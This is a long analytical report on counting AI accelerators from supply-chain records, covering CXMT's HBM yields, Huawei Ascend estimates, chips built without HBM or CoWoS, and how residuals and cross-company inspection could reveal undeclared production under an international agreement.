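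For 2026, an outside analyst has to estimate output from wafers and yields. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect this to reach almost 30,000 by the end of 2026. They model a yield of about 25 percent for eight-layer HBM3 stacks. In that model, 35 percent of the memory dies work, and 70 percent of the output survives stacking and packaging.

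Epoch AI assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished Ascend, so chips finished in 2026 would come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If capacity rose steadily during 2026, that period would account for roughly 90,000 wafers, a quarter of a full year's output at the December rate.

A rough calculation can then test Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 950DTs:

1. If CXMT matches the density of SK hynix's HBM3, each wafer holds about 1,200 gigabytes before any losses.
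2. At a 25 percent yield, 90,000 wafers produce 27 million gigabytes of working HBM.
3. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller Chinese company, makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Huawei's total is 23 million gigabytes.
4. With 96 gigabytes per chip and an 80 percent packaging yield, that is enough for about 190,000 950DTs.

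A yield of 20 percent would lower the result to about 150,000 chips, and 30 percent would raise it to about 230,000. CXMT's density is probably lower than SK hynix's, which would reduce all three numbers. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is possible but looks high.

Recent news also suggests a lower number. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report from late October that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to begin limited production within two months. HBM3E from that production would arrive too late for almost any Ascend finished in 2026.

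The reported yield is close to what Wang and colleagues modeled in June for HBM3, an older product, but they expected a lower yield for twelve-layer HBM3E. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) appeared a day after the Reuters report and gives the same yield of 20 to 30 percent, so it is unlikely to be separate evidence.

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* is more optimistic and reports that CXMT had already begun making HBM3E in small quantities. This could still be consistent with the Reuters report if those small quantities were the samples.

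CXMT also has a financial reason to make little HBM. Wang and colleagues calculate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM gives more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, and ordinary DRAM was more profitable in 2026. They expect the Chinese government to push the company toward HBM anyway.

Huawei appears to have an unidentified source of HBM. In late November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source, although no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. According to Epoch AI, the older stacks in the stockpile do not fit the 950DT. The remaining possibilities are early Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or a mixture.

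Huawei's plans for its next chip, the 960DT, suggest that China's own supply of HBM is still short. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will mostly use Samsung and SK hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. It would have little reason to do this if CXMT could supply enough. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, which Reuters attributes to the cost of HBM.

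Large orders for the 950DT don't settle the matter. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them at one data center. That is half of Epoch AI's total for 2026, but Huawei could deliver many of those chips in 2027.

### What can a teardown prove?

Huawei does not disclose which companies make its chips' parts, but a teardown identifies them. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK hynix in multiple samples. Patel and colleagues had already reported that TechInsights, the US government and others found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they examined.

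These findings support the idea that Huawei was relying on stockpiled foreign parts, but they can't show what share of all Ascend chips contained them. If SMIC had made the dies for half of the chips, five chosen at random would all have TSMC dies only about 3 percent of the time. If SMIC's share was a quarter, that would happen 24 percent of the time. A few teardowns can therefore make an SMIC share of half or more unlikely, but they can't rule out a quarter. The samples also weren't random, and chips from early batches would be more likely to have TSMC dies.

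A teardown can also give a rough date for a part. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC said the die in the 910C was the same one TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024, not a newer product. It also said it had since stopped making and selling such chips. This fits a stockpile of old dies better than a continuing supply, though a die of the same design could have been made later.

One supplier's sales are not enough for a count. An analyst who used only Samsung's 11.4 million stacks would miss the SK hynix memory. SK hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020, according to Stan, so its stacks probably reached Huawei through other buyers.

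Teardowns of other products can help estimate what SMIC can make. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC used its newest process, N+3, for a Huawei phone processor. The firm doubts that N+3 is suitable for data-center AI chips, because larger dies would have low yields. Epoch AI nonetheless believes that the Ascend 950 uses N+3.

Huawei has reduced the problem by making the dies smaller. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimeters each, compared with 665 in the 910C. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of phone processors measuring 137 square millimeters work, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimeters would. At the same defect density, about 35 percent of the 950's dies would work, but only 18 percent of dies as large as the 910C's.

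Even a 35 percent yield would probably not limit Huawei's output in 2026. A wafer with about 140 of these dies would have around 50 good ones, enough for 25 chips. At an 80 percent packaging yield, making 1.07 million 950PRs and 950DTs would take about 4,500 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month across all its advanced processes in 2026, though only some of that capacity can run N+3.

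A teardown of the 950DT could identify the maker of its memory. Finding out whether Huawei was changing suppliers would require teardowns of several units from different months and customers.

### Can anyone count from Chinese packaging?

The evidence about China is weakest for packaging. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as experienced Chinese packaging companies and considers packaging one of China's strengths. Wang and colleagues report that Tongfu works closely with CXMT, and Patel and colleagues write that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM. None of these sources gives a figure for how many interposer wafers Chinese firms can process, so an outside analyst cannot repeat the calculation that works for TSMC.

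Running the calculation backward gives the capacity that Huawei must have used. The two logic dies and eight memory stacks in a 910C cover about 2,300 square millimeters, so about 21 packages would fit on a wafer. A 910B covers half that area, so about 45 would fit. At an 80 percent yield, the 805,000 Ascends of 2025 would have taken about 43,000 wafers, or 3,600 a month. That is about 5 percent of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025.

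This figure is a minimum, because Chinese firms may have had idle lines or packaged chips for other designers. It also comes from an estimate of how many Ascends Huawei made, so it can't be used to check that estimate.

Packaging yield is almost as uncertain. According to TrendForce, CSIS's industry sources said that about 75 percent of 910Cs had completed advanced packaging. If the rest failed, the yield is close to the 80 percent that Epoch AI assumes. But the rest may still have been waiting to be packaged when the sources spoke.

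Counting all of China's accelerators would be even harder. Cambricon, MetaX, Iluvatar CoreX and others compete with Huawei for the same memory, and their chips need different amounts of it. Reuters reports that Iluvatar CoreX alone is supplying 100,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026. Assigning all of China's HBM to Huawei would give the wrong total for both Huawei and the country.

An inspector with access to Chinese factories would do best to start with the packaging companies. Every Ascend described here combines several dies in one package, so it must pass through a packaging line whether its memory came from a stockpile, a smuggler or CXMT. The inspector could also use a record of each package's design to tell the 950PR from the 950DT.

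Checking those records would become harder as Huawei replaced its foreign suppliers. An inspector could compare Huawei's figures for the 910C with records from TSMC and Samsung. But if SMIC made all the logic dies and CXMT all the memory, only companies in China would have records of the main parts.

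## Which accelerators skip these steps, and what else uses them?

Nearly all large accelerators made in 2025 used both CoWoS-type packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The exceptions grew in 2026, mainly because Nvidia began selling a chip with no HBM. Server processors are also using more of the world's CoWoS capacity. A packaging count can therefore miss some accelerators and include chips that aren't accelerators.

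### Chips without high-bandwidth memory

A chip can do without HBM by keeping its data in SRAM, fast memory built into the logic die. SRAM takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM, so each die has room for very little. The startup Groq designed such chips for inference, which means running trained models. Nvidia bought Groq's inference technology for $20 billion, according to TechInsights' *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), and sells the latest chip as the Groq 3.

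The Groq 3 appears in neither TSMC's packaging records nor the memory makers' HBM records. Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometer process, so, as ServeTheHome (2026) points out, Nvidia doesn't have to give up any of its TSMC wafers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* relays a Taiwanese press report that output will reach 1.5 million chips in 2026 and 2.5 million in 2027, including a successor. The 2026 figure may be too high, since Nvidia announced the start of mass production only in late August.

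Samsung's wafer records would include these chips, but public estimates of the wafers don't match the reported output. Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*, puts the input at about 10,000 wafers a month, rising above 15,000 in 2027. A wafer fits about 60 dies of the largest printable size. At 10,000 to 15,000 wafers a month, Samsung would make 7 to 11 million dies in 2027, or more if the dies are smaller. An output of 2.5 million chips would mean at most 35 percent of the dies worked. It seems more likely that one of the estimates is wrong or many of the wafers are for later sales.

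An inspector could avoid the yield problem by counting later in the supply chain. Wccftech reports that Foxconn is the only supplier of the computing trays for Groq 3 racks, and NVIDIA lists 256 chips per rack. Foxconn's delivery records would therefore give a nearly direct count of the chips.

Cerebras, another American company, also relies on SRAM, but makes each chip from an entire wafer. TSMC manufactures these wafers, so a record of Cerebras's wafers would be close to a count of its finished chips. The unit of counting matters a lot, though, because one Cerebras chip has about as much silicon as 60 H100 dies. Epoch AI's chip sales data covers six designers, but not Cerebras or Groq.

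Other chips, such as Nvidia's L40, a cheaper data-center chip from 2023, use the graphics memory found in gaming cards. An analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for that year, but Epoch AI found too little information to count L40s separately, so it left their revenue in the H100 total. At $30,000 per H100, that revenue would be counted as 67,000 to 100,000 extra H100s. Wafer records would not separate L40s from gaming cards well either, because Nvidia uses the same die design in both.

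Mobile memory is the other alternative. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably uses it, but the chip still has to pass through a packaging line.

### How much does a chip lose without HBM?

Missing these chips would matter less if they were much worse at AI work. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory for each new token, or piece of a word. For a single user and a model that uses all its weights for every token, the speed limit is:

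tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second from its HBM, and an L40 can read about 0.86 from its graphics memory. If generating each token requires reading 40 gigabytes of weights, the limit is 84 tokens per second on the H100 and 22 on the L40. Serving many users at once produces more tokens per read, but the L40 remains at a disadvantage.

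SRAM chips have the opposite problem, because their memory is fast but small. According to Counterpoint Research's *GTC 2026 NVIDIA’s LPU Strategy and the Rise of Agentic AI Infrastructure*, a Groq 3 reads 150 terabytes per second, almost seven times as much as Nvidia's Rubin, but holds only about 500 megabytes. A full rack of 256 chips holds 128 gigabytes, less than a single B200. Storing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take 2,000 Groq 3s, or nearly eight racks, compared with four B300s.

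*NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* (morethanmoore, 2026) explains that this limit made large Groq installations impractical for most customers. Nvidia works around the limit by pairing Groq 3 racks with racks of Rubins, which have HBM, and passing the work for each token between them. For models with trillions of weights, Nvidia claims this gives up to 35 times the output per megawatt of a Blackwell system working alone.

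Training needs even more memory because the chips also have to store the corrections to each weight and running averages of past corrections. A common method uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes for a trillion weights. Holding that much would take 56 B300s or 32,000 Groq 3s. Nvidia describes the Groq 3 as less suited to training and leaves that work to its GPUs, according to *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객* (권, 2026).

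HBM is therefore still a good guide to how much capacity exists for training large models. Cerebras is a partial exception, since its systems can train a model by keeping the weights in a separate memory unit and streaming them to the chip. HBM is a worse guide to inference capacity, which determines how many users or AI agents a company can serve.

Pairing Groq 3 racks with Rubin racks leaves some indirect evidence of the Groq 3s. If Nvidia sold one rack of 72 Rubins with every Groq 3 rack, 1.5 million Groq 3s would come with about 420,000 Rubins, all of which would appear in the HBM records. But customers could choose a different ratio, so we can't calculate the number of Groq 3s from the number of Rubins.

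### Chips that other companies package

TSMC's share of accelerator packaging is falling. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them and other firms packaging the remaining 3.7 million or so. For 2025, DIGITIMES had expected other firms to package about 8 percent using CoWoS-like methods, although the 2025 and 2027 figures may not cover exactly the same chips.

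Some packaging work is going to Amkor and ASE, so counting accelerators increasingly requires their records too. 金融界's *大摩回击“AI资本开支见顶论”，预计2028年AI半导体资本开支继续“超车”，2.5D封装产能再增50%* (2026) summarizes Morgan Stanley's forecast that firms other than TSMC will have capacity for 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028. With TSMC at 260,000, they would have 30 percent of the total.

Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small pieces of silicon buried in the substrate only where two dies need a dense connection. There is no interposer wafer to count, so Morgan Stanley converts the capacity of the newest version, EMIB-T, into an equivalent number of CoWoS wafers. One EMIB-T panel holds 16 packages of nine reticles each, about four times as many as a CoWoS wafer. Mistaking Morgan Stanley's wafer equivalents for panels would overcount the chips by a factor of about four.

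The main chip to use EMIB-T is a Google TPU code-named Humufish, which Google is developing with MediaTek. Morgan Stanley expects Intel to package nearly 3 million of them by the end of 2028. It also forecasts that average EMIB-T capacity will rise from 5,000 wafer equivalents a month in 2026 to between 40,000 and 45,000 in 2028, when EMIB-T would have 10 to 15 percent of the market for this kind of packaging.

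It is less clear how Amazon packages Trainium3. 金融界 names the chip as a main user of EMIB-M, an older version of Intel's process, but Morgan Stanley's February 2025 forecast assigned it CoWoS wafers. Amazon may have switched, or it may use both. Morgan Stanley expects 1.7 million Trainium3s in 2026 and 2 million in 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*). If they all use EMIB, a CoWoS count for 2026 would miss more than a tenth of the world's accelerators.

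TSMC's own panel-based packaging will cause a smaller problem. Morgan Stanley expects it to start in 2028 with the equivalent of 5,000 to 10,000 wafers a month, probably for Nvidia's Feynman Ultra. TSMC's records would still include these chips, but an analyst who counted only CoWoS wafers would miss them.

The table lists the main exceptions.

| Accelerator | Reported or forecast volume | Records that miss it | Records that still include it |
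|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 and successor (SRAM) | 1.5 million in 2026, 2.5 million in 2027 | CoWoS and HBM | Samsung's wafers, Foxconn's trays |
| Cerebras (SRAM) | Unknown | CoWoS and HBM | TSMC's wafers |
| Nvidia L40 (graphics memory) | $2 billion to $3 billion of sales in 2023 | CoWoS and HBM | TSMC's wafers, mixed with gaming chips |
| Huawei 950PR (probably mobile memory) | 750,000 in 2026 | TSMC's CoWoS and HBM | Chinese packaging |
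| H200s packaged by Amkor | 400,000 to 500,000 in 2026 | TSMC's CoWoS | HBM, Amkor's packaging |
| Trainium3, if packaged with EMIB | 1.7 million in 2026, 2 million in 2027 | CoWoS | HBM, TSMC's wafers, Intel's packaging |
| Humufish (EMIB-T) | Nearly 3 million by the end of 2028 | CoWoS | HBM, Intel's packaging |
| Feynman Ultra (panels) | Unknown, from 2028 | CoWoS wafer counts | HBM, TSMC's panels |

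Most of the accelerators that avoid CoWoS still need HBM, so a memory count misses fewer of them than a packaging count does. Comparing the two counts can reveal chips packaged by a company the analyst didn't know about.

### What else uses CoWoS and HBM?

In 2025, other products could not have distorted a CoWoS count by much, because the four largest AI chip designers used about 87 percent of the supply. The possible distortion is growing as server processors get larger and adopt the same packaging. AI agents also need many ordinary processors to run the programs and tools they call.

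According to Yang, Morgan Stanley predicted in August 2026 that this demand would raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 and lower Nvidia's. In the bank's September figures, reported in 金融界, AMD's use rises from 130,000 wafers in 2026 to 345,000 in 2027, and its share of world demand rises from 9 to 14 percent. Nvidia's share falls from 56 to 49 percent.

None of the increase in AMD's share comes from accelerators. Its new server processor, Venice, takes 50,000 wafers in 2026 and 210,000 in 2027. That leaves about 80,000 wafers for accelerators in 2026 and 135,000 in 2027, which is between 5 and 6 percent of world demand in both years. An analyst who treated all of AMD's 2027 wafers as accelerators would overestimate its accelerator wafers by a factor of about 2.6.

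Nvidia's Vera processor also uses CoWoS. *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs With 6.75M Units* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a June forecast by Morgan Stanley that Nvidia would use about 910,000 wafers for its AI chips in 2027, 40 percent more than in 2026. Subtracting the June figures for AI chips from the bank's September totals for Nvidia gives a rough estimate of the company's other wafer use, most of which is probably for Vera.

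| CoWoS wafers | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, accelerators | About 650,000 | About 910,000 |
| Nvidia, other chips | About 130,000 | About 310,000 |
| AMD, accelerators | About 80,000 | About 135,000 |
| AMD, Venice | 50,000 | 210,000 |
| All other customers | 484,000 | 942,000 |
| Total | 1,394,000 | 2,509,000 |

On these figures, Nvidia's and AMD's processors take about 13 percent of CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 21 percent in 2027. Treating every 2027 wafer as an accelerator wafer would inflate the count by at least 26 percent.

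Forecasts for processors are unstable. In June, Morgan Stanley expected AMD to make 6.75 million Venice processors in 2027. By September the forecast had fallen to 4.4 million because outside packaging firms were expanding more slowly than planned. TSMC would have to package some of the processors itself, using about 80,000 wafers that AMD might otherwise have used for accelerators.

By contrast, DIGITIMES reported in November that TSMC was giving AI accelerators priority, which pushed server processors to ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor (*伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor*, 2026). If this continues, accelerators will make up a larger share of TSMC's records and a smaller share of the outside firms' records, so an analyst would need different assumptions for each company.

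*AMD opens EFB front beyond CoWoS, putting Taiwan substrate trio in play* (Wang, 2026) reports that AMD is also turning to EFB, a packaging method that places silicon bridges in a layer above the substrate. AMD may move some processors to EFB, but Morgan Stanley expects all of its AI chips in 2027 to stay on TSMC's CoWoS, so the change would mostly remove processors rather than AI chips from the count.

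Memory records can help separate processors from accelerators. Venice and Vera use ordinary or mobile DRAM outside the package, so they appear in CoWoS records but not in HBM records. If the accelerator count from packaging records is much higher than the HBM supply allows, processors are a likely reason.

Some network and programmable chips are harder to separate because they would look like accelerators in both the packaging and the HBM records. Certain Broadcom router chips carry HBM, as do some of AMD's programmable chips, whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. Morgan Stanley includes network chips among the users of advanced packaging, but 金融界 gives no volume for them. In 2025, these network and programmable chips can't have used more than the small shares of CoWoS and HBM that the four AI designers left. An inspector with a list of part numbers could easily remove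 them from the count.

### How much computing capacity do the records miss?

Counting chips overstates how much HBM records miss, because most accelerators without HBM are less powerful than Nvidia's best. It is better to measure the gap in H100-equivalents, but that requires an estimate of the world total for 2026.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents to be less than 4 percent of what Nvidia ships in 2026, so Nvidia's total would be above 22 million H100-equivalents. Growth rates in DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) imply that 15.8 million accelerators will ship worldwide in 2026, 7.7 million of them Nvidia's. If the other 8.1 million average one to two H100-equivalents each, the world total is roughly 30 to 38 million H100-equivalents.

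The HBM records miss two large groups of chips in 2026:

- The 1.5 million Groq 3s add 0.75 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents, assuming each does between half as much computing as an H100 and the same amount.
- The 750,000 950PRs add about 0.4 million, at the average for Huawei's chips that year.

Together they make up 3 to 6 percent of the world's new computing capacity, compared with about 13 percent of the chips. The share is higher if Samsung's wafer figures are a better guide to Groq 3 output than the press report.

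TSMC's CoWoS records also omit Huawei's other Ascends and the H200s that Amkor packages, which raises the missing share to between 5 and 9 percent. Trainium3 could raise it to between 11 and 16 percent, assuming 1.7 million chips at about 1.3 H100-equivalents each.

There is less evidence for 2025. Even if sales of graphics-memory cards reached $3 billion, the top of the L40 forecast for 2023, they would be under 3 percent of Nvidia's $111 billion in data-center computing revenue for nine months of 2025. The best figure for the share of accelerators that a packaging count would miss is DIGITIMES's 8 percent, or closer to 12 percent if that figure left out Huawei.

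| Record | Share missed in 2025 | Share missed in 2026 | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | A few percent at most | 3 to 6% | Little change |
| TSMC's CoWoS | About 8 to 12% | 5 to 9%, or 11 to 16% if Trainium3 uses EMIB | About 14% of accelerators |

The outlook for HBM is steady because Groq output is expected to grow 67 percent, close to the 64.5 percent expected for the rest of the market. Groq's share of computing capacity could even fall as Rubin and other more powerful chips replace older ones.

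Estimates of the world total differ by more than any of these gaps. *Google TPU v10 不再是單一贏家* (謝, 2026) reports that DIGITIMES expects 26 million accelerators in 2027, while Morgan Stanley based its estimate of electricity demand on about 19 million GPUs and custom AI chips. The two may define an accelerator differently, but the difference of about 7 million is almost three times the expected output of Groq chips.

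### Why does scarcity weaken a record?

A shortage of a component makes its records more useful for counting accelerators, but it also gives companies a reason to rely less on that component. They can buy from another supplier, as AMD is doing for Venice, or adopt a different process, as Google is doing with EMIB-T. In both cases, some chips no longer appear in the records analysts know best.

Designers can also put less of the scarce component into each chip. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia is considering several memory sizes for Rubin Ultra to reduce the HBM per chip. If Nvidia cut the planned 1,024 gigabytes to 768, an analyst who still divided the memory supply by 1,024 would miss a quarter of the chips. This error is harder to notice than one caused by a new product without HBM, because the chip's name and the number of packages could stay the same.

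The largest change is to design a chip that doesn't need the component, as Huawei did with the 950PR. Nvidia probably bought Groq's technology for more than one reason, including the speed of SRAM, but the Groq 3 also lets Nvidia sell more computing capacity without using more HBM or TSMC packaging.

An international agreement limiting HBM would have a similar effect to a shortage. Designers who could make useful chips without HBM could sell more than their competitors, so the limit would encourage chips that don't appear in HBM records.

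Substitution has not yet reduced demand for either component. 謝 reports that Morgan Stanley expects HBM demand to rise from 29.9 billion gigabits in 2026 to 48.6 billion in 2027, an increase of 62 percent. (金融界 gives similar figures in gigabytes, which would mean an implausible 1,800 gigabytes or more per accelerator.) In September, the bank forecast an 80 percent increase in CoWoS demand.

Changes in packaging usually come with some warning, because new production lines take time to build. For example, Morgan Stanley published its forecast of Intel's 2028 capacity more than a year ahead. Changes in memory can be harder to foresee, as Patel and colleagues' forecast for Huawei showed.

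## Could these records reveal undeclared production?

Undeclared accelerators could be made with parts that a known supplier, such as SK hynix or TSMC, sold to an unidentified buyer, or with parts from a factory missing from the supply estimates. Public data can reveal unidentified buyers only when they take a very large amount, and it gives almost no warning of an unknown factory. An inspector with company records could find much smaller amounts, unless one government controlled all the companies and wanted to hide the production.

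### Subtracting the known users

An outside analyst can estimate how much of a component went to unidentified buyers by subtraction:

residual = total supply − amount used by known designers

Epoch AI calculates this residual for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Its clearest result is for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the fourth quarter of 2024, when the four largest US designers left 36 percent of the supply, or about $2.65 billion, unaccounted for. The residual fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million, in the next quarter.

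The timing matches reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect. Epoch AI values the seven million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent them in December at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Subtracting that value from the residual leaves roughly $1 billion to $1.3 billion, not far above the next quarter's $940 million. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* also values the purchases at more than $1 billion, but it uses the same figure of seven million stacks, so it is probably not independent evidence.

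The residual would have been much harder to interpret without the reports of stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used between 64 and 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, which left about a third of the supply unaccounted for. That share was not unusual in the fourth quarter, but the residual's dollar value grew by about $1 billion from the third quarter.

Chinese purchases also explain less of the residual earlier in the year. The residual totaled about $3.5 billion to $3.9 billion from January to September. Even if all the other stacks in the Chinese stockpile had arrived in those nine months, they would account for at most about 40 percent of it.

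A timing error could have exaggerated the fall in early 2025. Suppose Epoch AI assigned $500 million of HBM to the first quarter of 2025, about 9 percent of the designers' estimated use in that quarter, when they had used it in the fourth quarter of 2024. Correcting the error would lower the fourth-quarter residual from 36 to 29 percent and raise the first-quarter residual from 15 to 22 percent, making the fall a third as large.

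The result also came too late to serve as a warning. Epoch AI launched the dataset in May 2026, almost a year and a half after the stockpiling.

### Innocent reasons for a residual

Epoch AI treats the residual as a "meaningful but imperfect signal", because several ordinary things can produce one:

- Designers outside the four, such as Microsoft and Meta, use some of the supply.
- Some of it goes into products that aren't accelerators, such as server processors that use CoWoS or router chips that use HBM.
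- Packaging lines stand idle for part of the time. This affects only CoWoS, because the HBM supply figure comes from sales.
- Companies store parts. Epoch AI makes no allowance for HBM that Google or Amazon bought but had not yet used.
- The estimates of supply, chip sales, yields or production times are wrong.

The jump in the CoWoS residual in the second quarter of 2025 was probably a false alarm. The residual grew by roughly 25,000 wafers, enough for nearly 400,000 B200s, when TSMC opened new lines. An analyst looking for secret production might have found this more suspicious than the HBM residual of late 2024.

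A small residual doesn't rule out hidden use either. In the last quarter of 2025, only 3 percent of HBM was unaccounted for, enough for about 100,000 B300s. But Epoch AI assigned most of Nvidia's unfinished and unsold chips to that quarter. If Nvidia had used some of the memory for those chips earlier, the quarter's true residual would be larger.

Chips that go missing after their sale don't appear in the residual. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. Nvidia had already sold these chips, so their parts count as Nvidia's use.

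The method also fails if the supply figure leaves out a factory. If a secret plant makes both HBM and interposers, its output is missing from both the total supply and the known use, so the residual doesn't change. A known supplier could get the same result by leaving secret sales out of its published revenue.

### How large would hidden production have to be?

For 2025 as a whole, the CoWoS residual was 13 percent of supply, or about 83,000 wafers. At 16 packages per wafer and a 95 percent yield, that would make 1.26 million B200s. It is slightly more than the 81,000 wafers that Epoch AI estimates Google used that year. The residual is therefore large enough to include a hidden designer the size of Google, although most of it probably has an ordinary explanation. In its estimates for 2025, for example, Morgan Stanley assigns about 55,000 wafers to customers other than Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom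 and Amazon.

The table compares the residual with the wafers needed for clusters of different sizes. The Indiana campus is the one Amazon built for Anthropic, and its figure assumes 27 chips per wafer.

| Accelerators | CoWoS wafers needed | Share of 2025 supply |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 B200s | About 66 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 B200s | About 660 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 B200s | About 6,600 | 1% |
| 714,000 Trainium2s (the Indiana campus) | About 26,000 | 4% |
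| 1.26 million B200s (the whole residual) | About 83,000 | 13% |

The uncertainty in TSMC's capacity is larger than most of these amounts. The published year-end ranges imply a total of 600,000 to 690,000 wafers for 2025. If the four designers used 560,000, that leaves 40,000 to 130,000 wafers, enough for 0.6 million to 2 million B200s. A secret cluster of 100,000 B200s would be far too small to notice.

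Searching for the buildings would work better at that size, since satellites can reliably find data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But much smaller clusters could also matter. The treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 H100s could do that many operations in about 12 days. A cluster that small would use about 0.01 percent of a year's CoWoS supply, whether it had H100s or B200s.

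Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem. At a plant that handles plutonium as a powder or liquid, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference is rarely zero, because weighing and chemical analysis always involve some error. Inspectors compare the difference with the error they expect from their measurements. A difference well within that error is not evidence of theft, though it doesn't prove that nothing is missing.

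By the same test, a 10 percent HBM residual means little. In about 5 percent of Epoch AI's simulations for 2025, the four designers' estimated use exceeded the whole supply. If the errors are normally distributed, a 10 percent residual with a 5 percent chance of being negative has a standard deviation of about 6 percent of supply (10 ÷ 1.645), or $2.1 billion.

Suppose an analyst also knew exactly how much HBM the innocent users had bought, and would accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The analyst should then be suspicious of a residual $3.5 billion higher than expected (1.645 × $2.1 billion). Hidden use would have to be about $7 billion to have a 95 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. At $12 per gigabyte, that would buy the memory for 2 million B300s.

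The threshold is probably higher, because nobody knows exactly how much the legitimate users bought. The two calculations suggest that public data could reliably reveal hidden production only if that production reached one to two million large accelerators a year. A sudden purchase is easier to notice than steady use. The Chinese stockpiling was worth much less than $7 billion, but much of it happened in a single month, and journalists and analysts were already reporting it.

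### Matching one company's records with another's

An inspector working inside the companies would avoid most of these errors. HBM stacks are separate objects that workers can count, whereas plutonium has to be weighed or sampled. The remaining errors would come from miscounts, missing paperwork, goods in transit and scrap.

The table gives an invented example for a quarter in which TSMC packages only B300s, with eight memory stacks each. For simplicity, the number of half-finished packages is the same at the start and end of the quarter.

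| Record | Company that keeps it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks shipped to TSMC | SK hynix | 8,240,000 |
| Stacks received | TSMC | 8,200,000 |
| Stacks in storage at the start | TSMC | 400,000 |
| Stacks in storage at the end | TSMC | 480,000 |
| Working packages sent to Nvidia | TSMC | 990,000 |
| Failed packages scrapped | TSMC | 24,000 |
| Packages delivered to customers | Nvidia | 960,000 |
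| Increase in unsold packages | Nvidia | 30,000 |

The inspector would begin with the 40,000 stacks that SK hynix shipped but TSMC had not received. Shipping documents should show that they were in transit, and they should arrive early in the next quarter.

Next, the inspector would calculate how many stacks TSMC used. It received 8,200,000 and its stock grew by 80,000, so 8,120,000 must have gone into packages. The 990,000 working packages contain 7,920,000 of them and the 24,000 failed packages contain 192,000. That leaves 8,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 1,000 accelerators. Finally, Nvidia's deliveries and its increase in stock add up to 990,000 packages, the same number TSMC sent.

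If TSMC hid 100,000 working accelerators by recording them as failures, its yield would appear to fall from 98 percent to 88 percent. The inspector could ask to see the scrapped packages or compare the yield with that of similar products. Scrap also needs close attention because workshops in China have already removed HBM from packages and reused it.

TSMC could instead leave the 100,000 accelerators out of its records. SK hynix would then have to hide 800,000 stacks, worth about $350 million at $12 per gigabyte. The substrate makers would have to hide 100,000 substrates, and TSMC would have to remove 200,000 logic dies from its front-end records. The companies' payments, tax filings and customs declarations would have to match the false numbers.

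These companies answer to different governments, but that protection would be weaker for chips made by Samsung. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that Samsung produces both advanced logic and memory. An accelerator with a Samsung logic die and Samsung HBM would leave fewer independent records, especially if Samsung also packaged it.

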